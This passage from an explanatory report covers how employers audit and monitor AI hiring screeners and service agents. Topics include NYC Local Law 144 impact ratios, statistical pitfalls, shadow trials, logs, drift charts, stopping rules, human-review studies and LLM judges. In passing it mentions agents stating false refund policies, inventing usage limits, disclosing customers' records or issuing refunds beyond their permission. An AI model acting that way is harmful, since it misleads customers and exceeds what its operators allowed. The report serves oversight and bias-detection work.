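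This becomes harder when many details differ at once and affect one another. Keita and colleagues mention PopResume, a 2026 test by Yu and colleagues that separates group differences that arise through qualifications from those that arise through proxies. That distinction still depends on which details count as qualifications. One recruiter may see an employment gap as evidence of outdated skills, while another may see it as a proxy for sex. Settling this requires evidence of how people with such gaps perform on the job, which matched résumés don't contain.

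## Bias audits of real selection outcomes

An outcome audit compares the decisions a system actually made across groups. The auditor needs records of who applied, who advanced and which group each person belongs to. The audit can show that a screener excludes more women than men by penalizing employment gaps, which a paired test can't show because it holds qualifications constant.

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial automated systems, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded. The requirement comes from the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021), which took effect in July 2023. Employers may not use certain hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption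 of Final Rule* (2023) gives the definitions and calculations for these audits.

### Which tools and auditors qualify

The law applies to a tool that produces a simplified output, such as a score, a tag, a recommendation or a ranking, if the employer uses that output in one of three ways:

- It relies on the output alone.
- It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- It uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

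The law requires an audit of a résumé screener even if the tool only decides who gets an interview. But an employer that gives the tool's score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight can argue that the law doesn't apply, even if the recruiter usually sees the score before forming an opinion.

Several other sources of bias fall outside the law. It covers a tool only if a computer chose at least some of the tool's inputs and their weights, so a recruiter's handwritten rule to reject everyone with a two-year employment gap needs no audit. Software that only transcribes interviews or converts résumés from PDF files doesn't need one either. Because the rules define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific job, tools that search for people who haven't applied also appear to be exempt.

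Anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool can't audit it. During the audit, the auditor can't work for the vendor or an employer that uses the tool, or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor still chooses the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave many decisions to the auditor, including how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

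### Selection rates and impact ratios

If a tool decides who advances, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. This is done separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The categories come from a federal reporting form for employers, with two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups, which make 14 combinations. They don't include age or disability, so these audits would not reveal the bias against older candidates that Bone and colleagues found.

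The agency's rules include an invented audit of a résumé screener, with data from several employers. The table shows some of its results.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
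| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

There is almost no gap between men and women, and no racial group has a ratio below 0.8. But Black men do worse than Black women, which can be seen only when sex and race are considered together.

The example also contains a mistake. The tool selected 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants in the figures by race, but 172 of 395 in the figures for combinations of race and sex. These can't both be right, because the first set has 32 more selections but only 13 more applicants. With the second set, which matches the totals for men and women, the impact ratio for Hispanic applicants falls from 0.97 to 0.84. An auditor can catch errors like this by checking that the tables add up to the same totals.

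Employers must publish a summary of the audit in the employment section of their website, or link to it from there. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, and each group's size, rate and impact ratio. It must stay online for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to grant the request.

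The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 can comply by publishing it, though the figure might help someone sue under another law. The ratio is calculated using the method in the federal guidelines that the Justice Department called unconstitutional in June 2026, but a duty to publish puts less pressure on employers to equalise outcomes than a required minimum would.

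### Tools that give scores

Many screeners return a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor finds the median score of everyone in the sample and calculates a scoring rate:

scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median ÷ everyone in the group

The impact ratio is then the group's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. In the agency's second example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 54.3% of the men and 44.7% of the women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 44.7/54.3, or 0.82.

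Measuring selection at the median score lets an auditor combine data from employers that use different cut-offs, but the median may be far from any cut-off they use. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and 500 in each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 160 of them are from group A, it selects 16% of group A and 4% of group B, which is an impact ratio of 0.25.

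The city's first draft of the rules compared groups' average scores instead. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that neither measure can reliably detect bias, because each misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They work for Holistic AI, which audits such tools, and found that the measures could fail on real recruitment data as well as in theoretical examples. An auditor who knows the employer's cut-off score can avoid this problem by also calculating selection rates at that score. Coarse scales cause another problem. If a tool grades candidates from 1 to 5 and the median is 4, someone with a 4 counts the same as someone with a 1, because neither scored above the median.

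### Pooling jobs and employers

Combining decisions about different jobs can create a gap that exists in none of them. In this example, the screener selects both groups at the same rate for each job:

| | Group A: selected/applied | Group B: selected/applied | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 400/800 (50%) | 100/200 (50%) | 1.0 |
| Job 2 | 20/200 (10%) | 80/800 (10%) | 1.0 |
| Both jobs together | 420/1,000 (42%) | 180/1,000 (18%) | 0.43 |

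The pooled ratio is 0.43 because most people in group B applied for the job that was harder to get. An employer that saw only the pooled figure might replace a screener that treated the groups equally.

Pooling can also hide a real gap:

| | Group A: selected/applied | Group B: selected/applied | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 120/200 (60%) | 320/800 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 240/800 (30%) | 40/200 (20%) | 0.67 |
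| Both jobs together | 360/1,000 (36%) | 360/1,000 (36%) | 1.0 |

Here the screener disadvantages group B in both jobs, but most of group B applied for the easier one, and the two effects cancel out exactly. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

The remedy is to compare the groups within each job before adding up the results. Job 1 in the second example has 440 places for 1,000 applicants. If both groups had the same chance, group B's 800 applicants would get 352 places, but they got 320, a shortfall of 32. In job 2, group B would get 56 of the 280 places but got 40, a shortfall of 16. The total shortfall is 48 people, more than five standard deviations from the result expected by chance. The same calculation for the first example gives a shortfall of zero.

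Comparing groups within each job makes sense only if applicants chose the jobs themselves. An agent might instead read each résumé and choose which job to consider the person for. If it sent most of group B to the job with few places, that assignment would be the discriminatory step, and the pooled ratio of 0.43 would be the better warning.

Under the city's rules, an audit normally has to use historical data from the tool's real use, which can come from many employers. An employer can rely on other employers' data if it has contributed its own or has never used the tool. There is no minimum contribution, and nobody has to publish separate results for each job or employer. If one company's recruiters set up the tool in a way that disadvantages women and another's in a way that disadvantages men, a joint audit could show a ratio near 1 for both sexes.

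### Chance and small groups

An impact ratio of 0.84 passes the four-fifths rule, but that doesn't make the gap between Black and white applicants in the agency's example a matter of luck. A standard significance test compares the gap with the amount of random variation that samples of this size usually produce:

z = (r₁ − r₂) / √[r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and r is the selection rate for both groups combined. The rates of 51.7% for 797 white applicants and 43.6% for 390 Black applicants give a z of 2.6. If the tool treated the groups alike, a gap at least this large would appear less than 1% of the time.

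The ratio for the 17 Native American women is lower, at 0.79, and fails the four-fifths rule. But the gap between them and white men has a z of only 0.9, and chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. If the tool had selected eight of these women instead of seven, their ratio would have been 0.90.

A large enough sample makes even a trivial gap statistically significant, as with McNemar's test for paired results. An auditor should therefore report both the ratio and the significance test result, although the city's rules require only the ratio.

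Those rules also make small groups look worse than they are, because they compare every group with the one that has the highest rate. With many small groups, that rate is often high by luck. Suppose an unbiased tool scores 14 groups of 12 people, and everyone has an even chance of scoring above the median. The chance that at least one group will have three or fewer people above the median is still about 65%. In the agency's "culture fit" example, three of 12 Asian women scored above the median, which gave them an impact ratio of 0.33. One of the two groups with the highest rate had only four people.

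Auditors may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must explain why and still publish the group's size and rate. A minimum number of people would work better, because a percentage is a poor guide to whether a group is too small to measure. The four people in the "culture fit" example make up 2.4% of the sample, so the auditor has to include them. In an audit of a million applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 19,000, even though that is more than enough people for a precise estimate.

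If an employer has too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit", it may use test data instead and explain how it obtained the test data. The rules do not define that phrase. Statistical significance describes a measured gap, and a perfectly fair tool might show no significant gap no matter how many applicants it assessed. A useful definition would state how large a gap the audit must be able to detect.

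### Missing and estimated group data

Applicants may decline to state their race or sex. The city's auditors must report how many people fall into this unknown category but leave them out of the calculations. The agency's first example has 250 such people, about 9% of the total. If 100 of them were Black and the tool had selected only 20 of those, the true impact ratio for Black applicants would be about 0.75 instead of 0.84, and readers couldn't tell this from the published figures. An auditor can at least compare the unknown group's selection rate with everyone else's, since a large difference suggests that its members differ from the rest.

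Auditors can also estimate each person's group from their name and perhaps their address. Random mistakes in these estimates make groups look more alike than they are. Suppose a screener selects 40% of 1,000 people in group A and 20% of 1,000 people in group B, so the ratio is 0.5. If the method puts one person in five into the wrong group, the people it labels A will include 200 from group B, and the people it labels B will include 200 from group A. The selection rates become 36% and 24%, and the ratio rises to 0.67. Non-random mistakes can distort the ratio in either direction. For example, a method that recognises Black applicants mainly when they live in mostly Black neighbourhoods will measure how the screener treats people from those neighbourhoods.

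Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for the audit company Eticas, built software to run the city's tests. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), they list the choice of demographic groups and the reliability of data among the problems they met.

In Europe, privacy law also restricts how auditors can use sensitive data such as ethnic origin and health. A 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act widened the legal basis for processing such data to detect bias. This makes more audits possible, but employers still need applicants to provide the data. Employers are more likely to get it if they keep it separate from the application and tell applicants that neither the screener nor the recruiter will see it.

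### What the ratio leaves out

An impact ratio does not measure who could do the job, so an employer that chose between two vendors by their published ratios could buy the worse screener. To test whether a tool is valid, the auditor needs other evidence, such as work samples or the later performance of people the employer hired.

The ratio also makes gaps look small when a tool advances nearly everyone, as GPT-3.5-turbo did in Gao and colleagues' test, so an auditor should compare rejection rates too.

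### How many employers post audits

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%). Only 19 audits appeared in the first six months after the law took effect, according to research cited by Gaebler and colleagues. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in total, and they describe extensive difficulties in finding them.

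These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some use no automated tool, and others may have concluded that theirs falls outside the definition. Gaebler and colleagues write that employers have "unfettered discretion" to decide whether their tools are covered. When an employer's website has no audit, an outsider can't tell whether the employer is exempt, has interpreted the definition narrowly or is ignoring the law.

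Researchers from Cornell University, the research institute Data & Society and Consumer Reports studied how useful the law was to job seekers. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concludes that it is unrealistic to rely on applicants to find and use the published documents. Even an applicant who found an audit would learn little about her own case, because the results are averaged over many jobs and companies.

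### The State Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits government bodies, examined how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called the city's system ineffective.

The New York City agency that enforces Local Law 144 reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the State Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential violations at the same companies. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the agency had a formal workbook for such reviews and could consult the city's technology office, but used neither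 when deciding whether companies had complied.

The comparison is good evidence that the agency's reviews were weak, because both sides looked at the same companies. It doesn't reliably show how many employers comply, because the 32 companies came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that had already identified them as having posted audits. Employers that posted nothing were therefore excluded. The violations were also only potential, and a company could have more than one.

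The agency relied mainly on complaints and received only two about automated hiring tools in the period, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. The Comptroller's office tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 hotline. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the agency. In one case, the hotline told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

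In June, a few days before the period ended, the agency's commissioner told the City Council that the agency had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue to put education first (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She gave no sign of seeing so few complaints as a warning. She also said that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and that the previous administration had given it no new resources for this law.

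In its reply to the Comptroller, the agency said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But complaints would probably be rare even if many employers broke the law, because candidates who receive no notice don't know that a tool assessed them. The agency accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of bias audits and more technical advice. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells such audits, it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a way to find violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. These refusals leave the main weakness in place, because enforcement still depends on complaints and an employer that posts nothing is the least likely to attract one.

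### Enforcement in 2026

The agency has since gained a much larger budget and a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, told the council in May that the agency would have a budget of about $78.5 million and 561 authorised posts, more than ever before, of which 409 were filled. The cases he listed concerned delivery workers' pay, fast-food workers' schedules, hidden fees and deceptive sales, and none concerned Local Law 144.

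In the same month, a council member proposed a bill to create an AI oversight office within the agency. Hoodline reports that the office would run an online complaint portal, inform the public and recommend enforcement actions. In October, Levine described an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

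The agency is better able to enforce the law than it was during the Comptroller's audit, but only actual cases would show that it is doing so. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, so an employer that uses a tool for a year without an audit could owe more than $500,000, far more than most would expect to save by skipping the audit. How much this deters employers depends on how likely the agency is to notice a violation.

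### Whether to require such audits

The main advantage of outcome audits is that they reflect everything that influenced the screener, including employment gaps, which a name test misses. They also cover actual applicants, and an employer can repeat them every year to see whether a gap in selection rates is growing. If the results must be published, a vendor may fix a problem before its customers see them.

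Critics of the New York law mostly object that it requires too little. While the agency was still writing the rules, Schwarz, of the New York Civil Liberties Union, argued that the law "falls far short of providing comprehensive protections" and urged the agency to strengthen the rules. The final rules left out age and disability and allowed employers to avoid an audit by formally giving the tool less weight.

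An employer that publishes a low impact ratio gives potential plaintiffs evidence, and can avoid this by deciding that the law doesn't apply to it. Employers with good results therefore have more reason to publish, so the public audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are. A stricter definition of which tools need an audit would reduce this problem, as would requiring employers that use hiring software but claim an exemption to file a short explanation.

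Some employers and vendors can reasonably object that a low ratio may reflect who applied rather than how the tool judged them. Publishing results by job would partly answer that objection and take little extra work, because the auditor already needs the individual records. It would also create more small groups, so the auditor would have to add margins of error and combine the results across jobs by the method described above.

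Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires notices instead of audits, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Connecticut courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to look for bias in private, where a bad result does them less harm, but it leaves applicants and researchers with no figures to examine.

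## Monitoring and human review while the agent is in use

A yearly audit may find a fault only after the system has rejected thousands of people. Monitoring can find it sooner, and some checks can stop a bad output before it affects anyone. An employer can run the system for a while without acting on its outputs, compare each answer with company policy before sending it, or hold certain decisions until a person has looked at them. Logs, test cases, random reviews and charts usually reveal a fault after it occurs, but an employer that acts on them quickly can protect later applicants and customers.

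### Trial runs

In a trial run, often called shadow mode, the system processes real cases while staff decide them as before, without seeing its outputs. If recruiters shortlist 60 of 400 applicants and the screener also picks 60, but only 35 names are on both lists, the employer has 50 disagreements to study. The recruiters may be wrong, so whoever examines these cases shouldn't know which list each applicant was on. Comparing each group's selection rate on the two lists also gives an early sign of whether the screener would widen a gap between groups.

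An agent that can take actions has to work on a copy of the company's records during the trial, or it will issue real refunds. The trial also can't test the agent over a long conversation, because the customer is replying to a human employee and not to the agent's unsent answer. Because staff don't see the agent's outputs, the trial doesn't show how they would respond to them.

### The log

A good log lets someone reconstruct a decision months later. For each case, it should contain the input as the system received it, the model version, the instructions, any documents the agent looked up, the output, and every change a person made. Roy and colleagues would also keep the screening rules and permissions that applied at the time. Their design separates a finding that an applicant has a qualification from a manager's decision to waive that requirement, because a reviewer might otherwise mistake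 an authorised exception for a model error.

The log of human changes shows how often reviewers overrule the system. An override rate near zero is hard to interpret, because the system may be very accurate or the reviewers may be approving its decisions without checking them. An employer can find out which by adding a few cases with known errors to the review queue. The model's stated reasons also belong in the log, as part of its output rather than as evidence of how it reached the decision.

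### Known test cases

An employer can regularly test the live system with cases for which it already knows the right result. These might be a résumé that clearly meets the requirements, a pair of résumés that differ only in the name, or a refund question with and without the word "is". The test cases go through the same parser, instructions and tools as real cases, so they can reveal a change that the vendor didn't announce. The employer has to keep them out of its statistics and shortlists. In a system that ranks candidates, an invented applicant could otherwise take a real one's place.

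If a fault affects 5% of cases, a set of 20 similar test cases has a 64% chance of including at least one failure. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 cases, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The set also needs weak and borderline applicants, because strong résumés alone cannot reveal a difference in scoring that appears only among weaker ones. In one of Roy and colleagues' examples, GPT-OSS-120B scored a mid-level IT applicant 85 under each of two Indian surnames, one of which is associated with disadvantaged castes or tribes. After the researchers removed two qualifications, the score fell to 55 with that surname and 78 with the other. They found no significant effect of surnames overall and picked this example afterwards, so the difference may be due to chance.

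### Checking answers against policy

Before a customer service or HR agent sends an answer, a second step can search the company's policy for a passage that supports each claim. If a claim has no support, the software holds the answer or passes the question to a person. This check could have caught Air Canada's false statement about refunds and the invented one-device limit at Cursor. Refusals need the same check as promises, since a customer who is wrongly refused may give up.

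Ordinary code is better than a language model for parts of this work, such as comparing a refund with the price the customer paid or counting the days since a purchase. Neither method helps when the policy document is out of date, or when the agent quotes the right rule but applies it to the wrong facts.

### Holding decisions for review

Many systems give a probability with each prediction, and an employer can hold the uncertain ones for a person. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, measure uncertainty by entropy:

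H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the system's estimated probability of one of two outcomes. Entropy is 0 when the system is certain and 1 when p is 0.5. If the employer holds every case with an entropy of at least 0.9, it will hold those where p is between about 0.32 and 0.68.

This rule can delay some groups more than others even though it looks neutral, because predictions tend to be less certain for groups that are rare in the training data. Suppose the system holds 10% of applications from group A and 25% from group B for review, and each review takes a week. Group B then waits longer on average, and the employer may fill some interview places in the meantime. A system can also be poorly calibrated for one group, so that it overstates or understates the uncertainty of its predictions for that group.

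When a system is uncertain about a case, it can hide its prediction and leave the decision to a person, or it can show the prediction with a warning. Sargeant and colleagues compare these options under UK law on credit and reoffending decisions and conclude that the warning is legally safer, because everyone still receives the same kind of AI-assisted decision. They leave open whether it leads to better decisions. In hiring, there is a good argument for hiding the prediction, since a reviewer who has seen it may no longer judge independently. One compromise is to have the reviewer record a judgment before seeing the prediction.

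Reviewing only low-confidence decisions misses the errors a system makes with high confidence, so some employers will want to hold adverse decisions for human review as well. In screening, most decisions are adverse. If 900 of 1,000 applicants face rejection and a careful review takes four minutes, reviewing every rejection takes 60 hours of staff time for one vacancy. Holding every refusal is more practical in customer service if refusals are rare.

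### Random review of rejections

When an employer can't review every rejection, it can review a random sample. In the earlier example, 90 of the 900 rejected applicants would have done well. A reviewer who reads 50 of the rejected applications will on average come across five of them, and has less than a 1% chance of coming across none. The estimate will be rough, since five mistakes in 50 are consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 22%. But it is enough to show that something needs attention, and the employer can reopen the other 850 applications before it fills the job.

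Reviewers should see a mix of rejected and accepted applications without the system's decisions, so that they don't expect a weak candidate. If one group is small, the employer should review extra applications from it, because a simple random sample of 50 might include only two or three. Reviewers can still miss talent that a résumé doesn't show. The employer can get better evidence by interviewing a few randomly chosen people whom the screener would have rejected, though this costs more.

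### Charts that show drift

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in a system's inputs or results. An employer could test for it every month at the usual 5% level, but with no real change it would still have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Control charts, which manufacturers use to monitor production, therefore set wider limits. Suppose 400 people apply each week and the screener normally advances 20% of them. The limits are three standard deviations from the normal rate:

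0.20 ± 3 × √(0.20 × 0.80/400) = 0.14 and 0.26

If the true rate falls to 16%, each week has only about one chance in seven of dropping below 14%, so the alarm takes about seven weeks on average. A cumulative chart is faster because it adds up small shortfalls:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + 18 − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the selection rate in week t, in per cent, and the alarm goes off when the total, C, exceeds 5. At the normal rate of 20%, C usually stays near zero. At 16%, it grows by about two points a week and sets off the alarm after about three weeks. False alarms are roughly as rare as with the lower limit on the first chart.

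Employers can also chart each group's selection rate, the share of résumés the parser fails to read, or the number of customers who ask the same question twice. An alarm doesn't identify the cause, which may have nothing to do with the model. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examines a system that recommends candidates to recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Over 27 months, women's representation among its top recommendations rose slightly but significantly, although nobody retrained the model. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the mix of people in the CV database had changed.

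### Rules for stopping

An employer should decide in advance which events should stop the system, because a manager with a vacancy to fill will want to keep it running. Some events justify stopping it at once, such as an agent disclosing one customer's records to another or issuing refunds beyond its permission. For a chart alarm or a failed test pair, it may be enough to suspend automatic rejections while staff investigate. The rule should name who can stop the system and who can restart it.

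Stopping the agent works only if the employer has another way to do the work. A company that has dismissed half its recruiters can't easily return to manual screening, and applicants will suffer from the delay. The employer also has to deal with the decisions the agent has already made. With a good log, it can find every case the agent has handled since the last successful test and reopen the affected ones.

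### Why an update calls for a new test

A new model can change decisions even if the employer changes nothing else. It may use the scoring scale differently, so the old pass mark sets a different standard. Further training can also add a bias, as it did with age in IBM's Granite 4.

The best test is to run the old and new versions of the system on the same recent applications. Gao and Jiang recommend comparing how many people advance, who they are, and whether the same people advance when the system runs again. When they replaced a single call to GPT-5.5 with two agents, 42 borderline applicants gained a pass and six strong ones lost theirs, a net increase of 36. Across the two models they tested, the single call and the two agents disagreed about 21 strong applications. When Gao and Jiang reran all 21, six of the disagreements recurred every time, so chance variation doesn't explain them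 all.

That experiment changed the procedure rather than the model, which is a reason to repeat the test after any significant change. New instructions, a different parser or a revised policy document can all affect the results. An employer whose contract lets it fix the model version can at least choose when to retest.

### How long it takes to see a gap in outcomes

Some employers will prefer to wait and see whether selection rates differ. This takes far more applicants than most people would guess. Suppose a screener's true selection rates are 20% for group A and 16% for group B, an impact ratio of exactly 0.8. The number of applicants needed in each group is:

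n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

The selection rates are p₁ and p₂. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. So:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1600 + 0.1344)/0.04² = 7.84 × 184 ≈ 1,440

A small employer with 300 applicants a year, half from each group, would need almost ten years. After one year, it would have only about a 15% chance of detecting the gap. With 150 applicants per group, the test has 80% power only if the gap is at least as large as 20% versus 9%. Unequal groups make the wait longer. If group B supplies one applicant in ten, the employer needs about 750 people from group B and 6,700 from group A, which would take 25 years.

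By the time 1,440 people from group B have applied, the gap will have caused about 58 of them to miss out. Comparing how well the two groups perform once hired would take much longer, because few applicants get the job.

A finding of "no significant difference" in a small employer's own data is therefore almost no evidence that the agent is unbiased. Such an employer will learn more from paired tests, which can produce 1,000 comparisons in a day, and from reading a sample of rejected applications. It can also ask its vendor for results from many employers, compared job by job. A company with 100,000 applicants a year has enough data of its own, so it has little excuse for not checking.

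### Do people correct a biased recommendation?

Most employers rely on human review as their main safeguard. In a survey cited by the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review. The release also describes an experiment on how reviewers act when the AI is biased.

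That experiment, reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), collected usable data from 528 people in the US recruited through an online research platform. Each participant screened applicants for four jobs, drawn from 16 that ranged from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each job, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good work histories. The fifth was unqualified. Names and memberships of student or heritage associations indicated race.

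Participants saw no recommendations for the first job. For the other three, in random order, they saw balanced, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. The researchers simulated the AI to control its bias, and based the moderate level on tests of three real embedding models. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose either two white men and one other man, or the reverse. The table shows how often the white men were in the majority, alongside the AI's recommendations. The figures for people are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

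| AI recommendations | AI, well-paid jobs | People, well-paid jobs | AI, low-paid jobs | People, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white men | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias for other men | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Only white men | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Only other men | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

When the AI was moderately biased, people's choices did not differ significantly from its own. When it was severely biased, they resisted a little but still followed it about 85% to 90% of the time. Hiring experience made no clear difference. Participants who called the AI's recommendations unimportant largely resisted them when they matched familiar stereotypes, such as white men for well-paid jobs, but their choices still shifted by 49 percentage points on average when the AI had the opposite bias.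 This exploratory result suggests that people who guard against a bias they expect can still miss one they don't expect.

Wilson and colleagues also tested whether an implicit association test would help. The test uses reaction times in a sorting exercise to measure how strongly someone associates, for example, white people with high status. When participants took it before screening, choices that went against racial stereotypes rose by about 13%. The evidence for this is weak, because the overall interaction was statistically significant but none of the individual comparisons was. The interaction was also with the type of job, not with the AI's recommendations, so it doesn't show that the test made people less likely to follow a biased AI.

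The main result is strong for the situation the researchers created, but that situation made the AI's recommendation easy to follow. The four good candidates were equally qualified, so participants lost nothing by accepting it. Most participants were also not professional recruiters, and the researchers discarded the 15% of original trials in which participants chose the unqualified candidate. People might resist more when the AI recommends someone who is clearly worse. Still, many real decisions are between similar candidates, where a moderate bias is most likely to change the outcome.

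### Evidence from professionals

Two studies of professionals address the same question, though neither is a replication. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs and earned money according to how well a chosen applicant had done on an earlier task. The applicants were real people, and their task was either adding up numbers or deciding how much of a loan to repay.

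One group decided without AI grades. A second group received grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third received grades from an AI that used both and strongly favoured men, and the researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

These professionals followed the AI far less often than Wilson's participants did. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair AI no more than the biased one. Most would have earned more by always following the AI's recommendations, probably in part because it had learned from the same pool of applicants. The AI's bias still affected their choices. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the biased AI it became a preference for men.

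People who often ignored the AI still passed on its bias because even a small influence is enough if it is always in the same direction. For example, if the AI always recommends the man, a reviewer who accepts its choice in one case out of ten and otherwise picks men and women equally often will give men 55% of the places and women 45%, an impact ratio of 0.82. An employer who sees how often this reviewer disagrees with the AI might wrongly conclude that the review is working.

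German reviewers also tended to prefer German applicants, and Italian reviewers preferred Italians. The fair AI didn't reduce this nationality bias. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI and said they rarely learned whether their decisions had been right. They also put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so asking reviewers to "be fair" is unlikely to achieve much if managers reward them for something else.

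The most encouraging evidence comes from Jobindex, where Kaya and Bogers analysed recruiters' work on 58,765 real jobs between 2023 and 2025. For each job, the system recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could use the list or skip it, then search the database themselves, and they contacted an average of 23 people per job. The recruiters couldn't see names, photos or gender. Kaya and Bogers inferred gender from first names where people had not stated it, then divided the share of women selected by the share of men selected.

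For the jobs in which recruiters used the list, the ratio would have been 0.71 if they had simply contacted the people at the top. It was 0.79 among the people they actually contacted from the list and 0.88 among those they later found in their own searches, which brought the overall ratio to 0.85. For jobs in which they skipped the list, it was 0.81.

The first comparison is the most reliable because it covers the same jobs, and it suggests that review removed part of the imbalance. The comparison with skipped jobs is weaker because recruiters chose when to use the list, so the skipped jobs may have involved different kinds of work. The ratios also use everyone in the database as the baseline, so they partly reflect which occupations were hiring. One of the two authors works for Jobindex.

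Several differences could explain why these recruiters did better than Wilson's participants. The recruiters could look beyond the list, did this work every day, and chose about 23 people instead of three. The time they spent on each candidate may also matter. The ratio was 0.65 for recommended people whose summaries they merely saw and 0.74 for those whose full CVs they opened. The researchers think closer attention led to fairer choices, though the data can't prove it.

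Together, the three studies support human review only when the reviewer has enough time, information the AI didn't supply, and the ability to choose someone the AI left out. Employers can test their reviewers by giving two groups the same applicants with different AI recommendations. If the groups' choices follow the recommendations, the review isn't independent.

### Models that judge other models

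No company can have people read every conversation its service agent conducts, so many use a second language model to judge the agent's answers. In a study of contact-centre ratings by Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, four of the models tested as judges were wrong on about one question in five. This gives a fair idea of how reliable such judges are, although human employees had handled the calls in the study.

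When errors are rare, most of the answers flagged by a judge with 80% accuracy are actually correct. Suppose an agent gives 10,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. A judge that is right 80% of the time on both good and bad answers will flag 160 of the wrong ones and miss 40, but it will also flag 1,960 correct ones. Only about one flag in 13 is a real error, so staff who check the flags may soon stop taking them seriously.

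The flags can still help to estimate the overall error rate if the company knows how often the judge is wrong:

error rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate)/(detection rate − false-flag rate)

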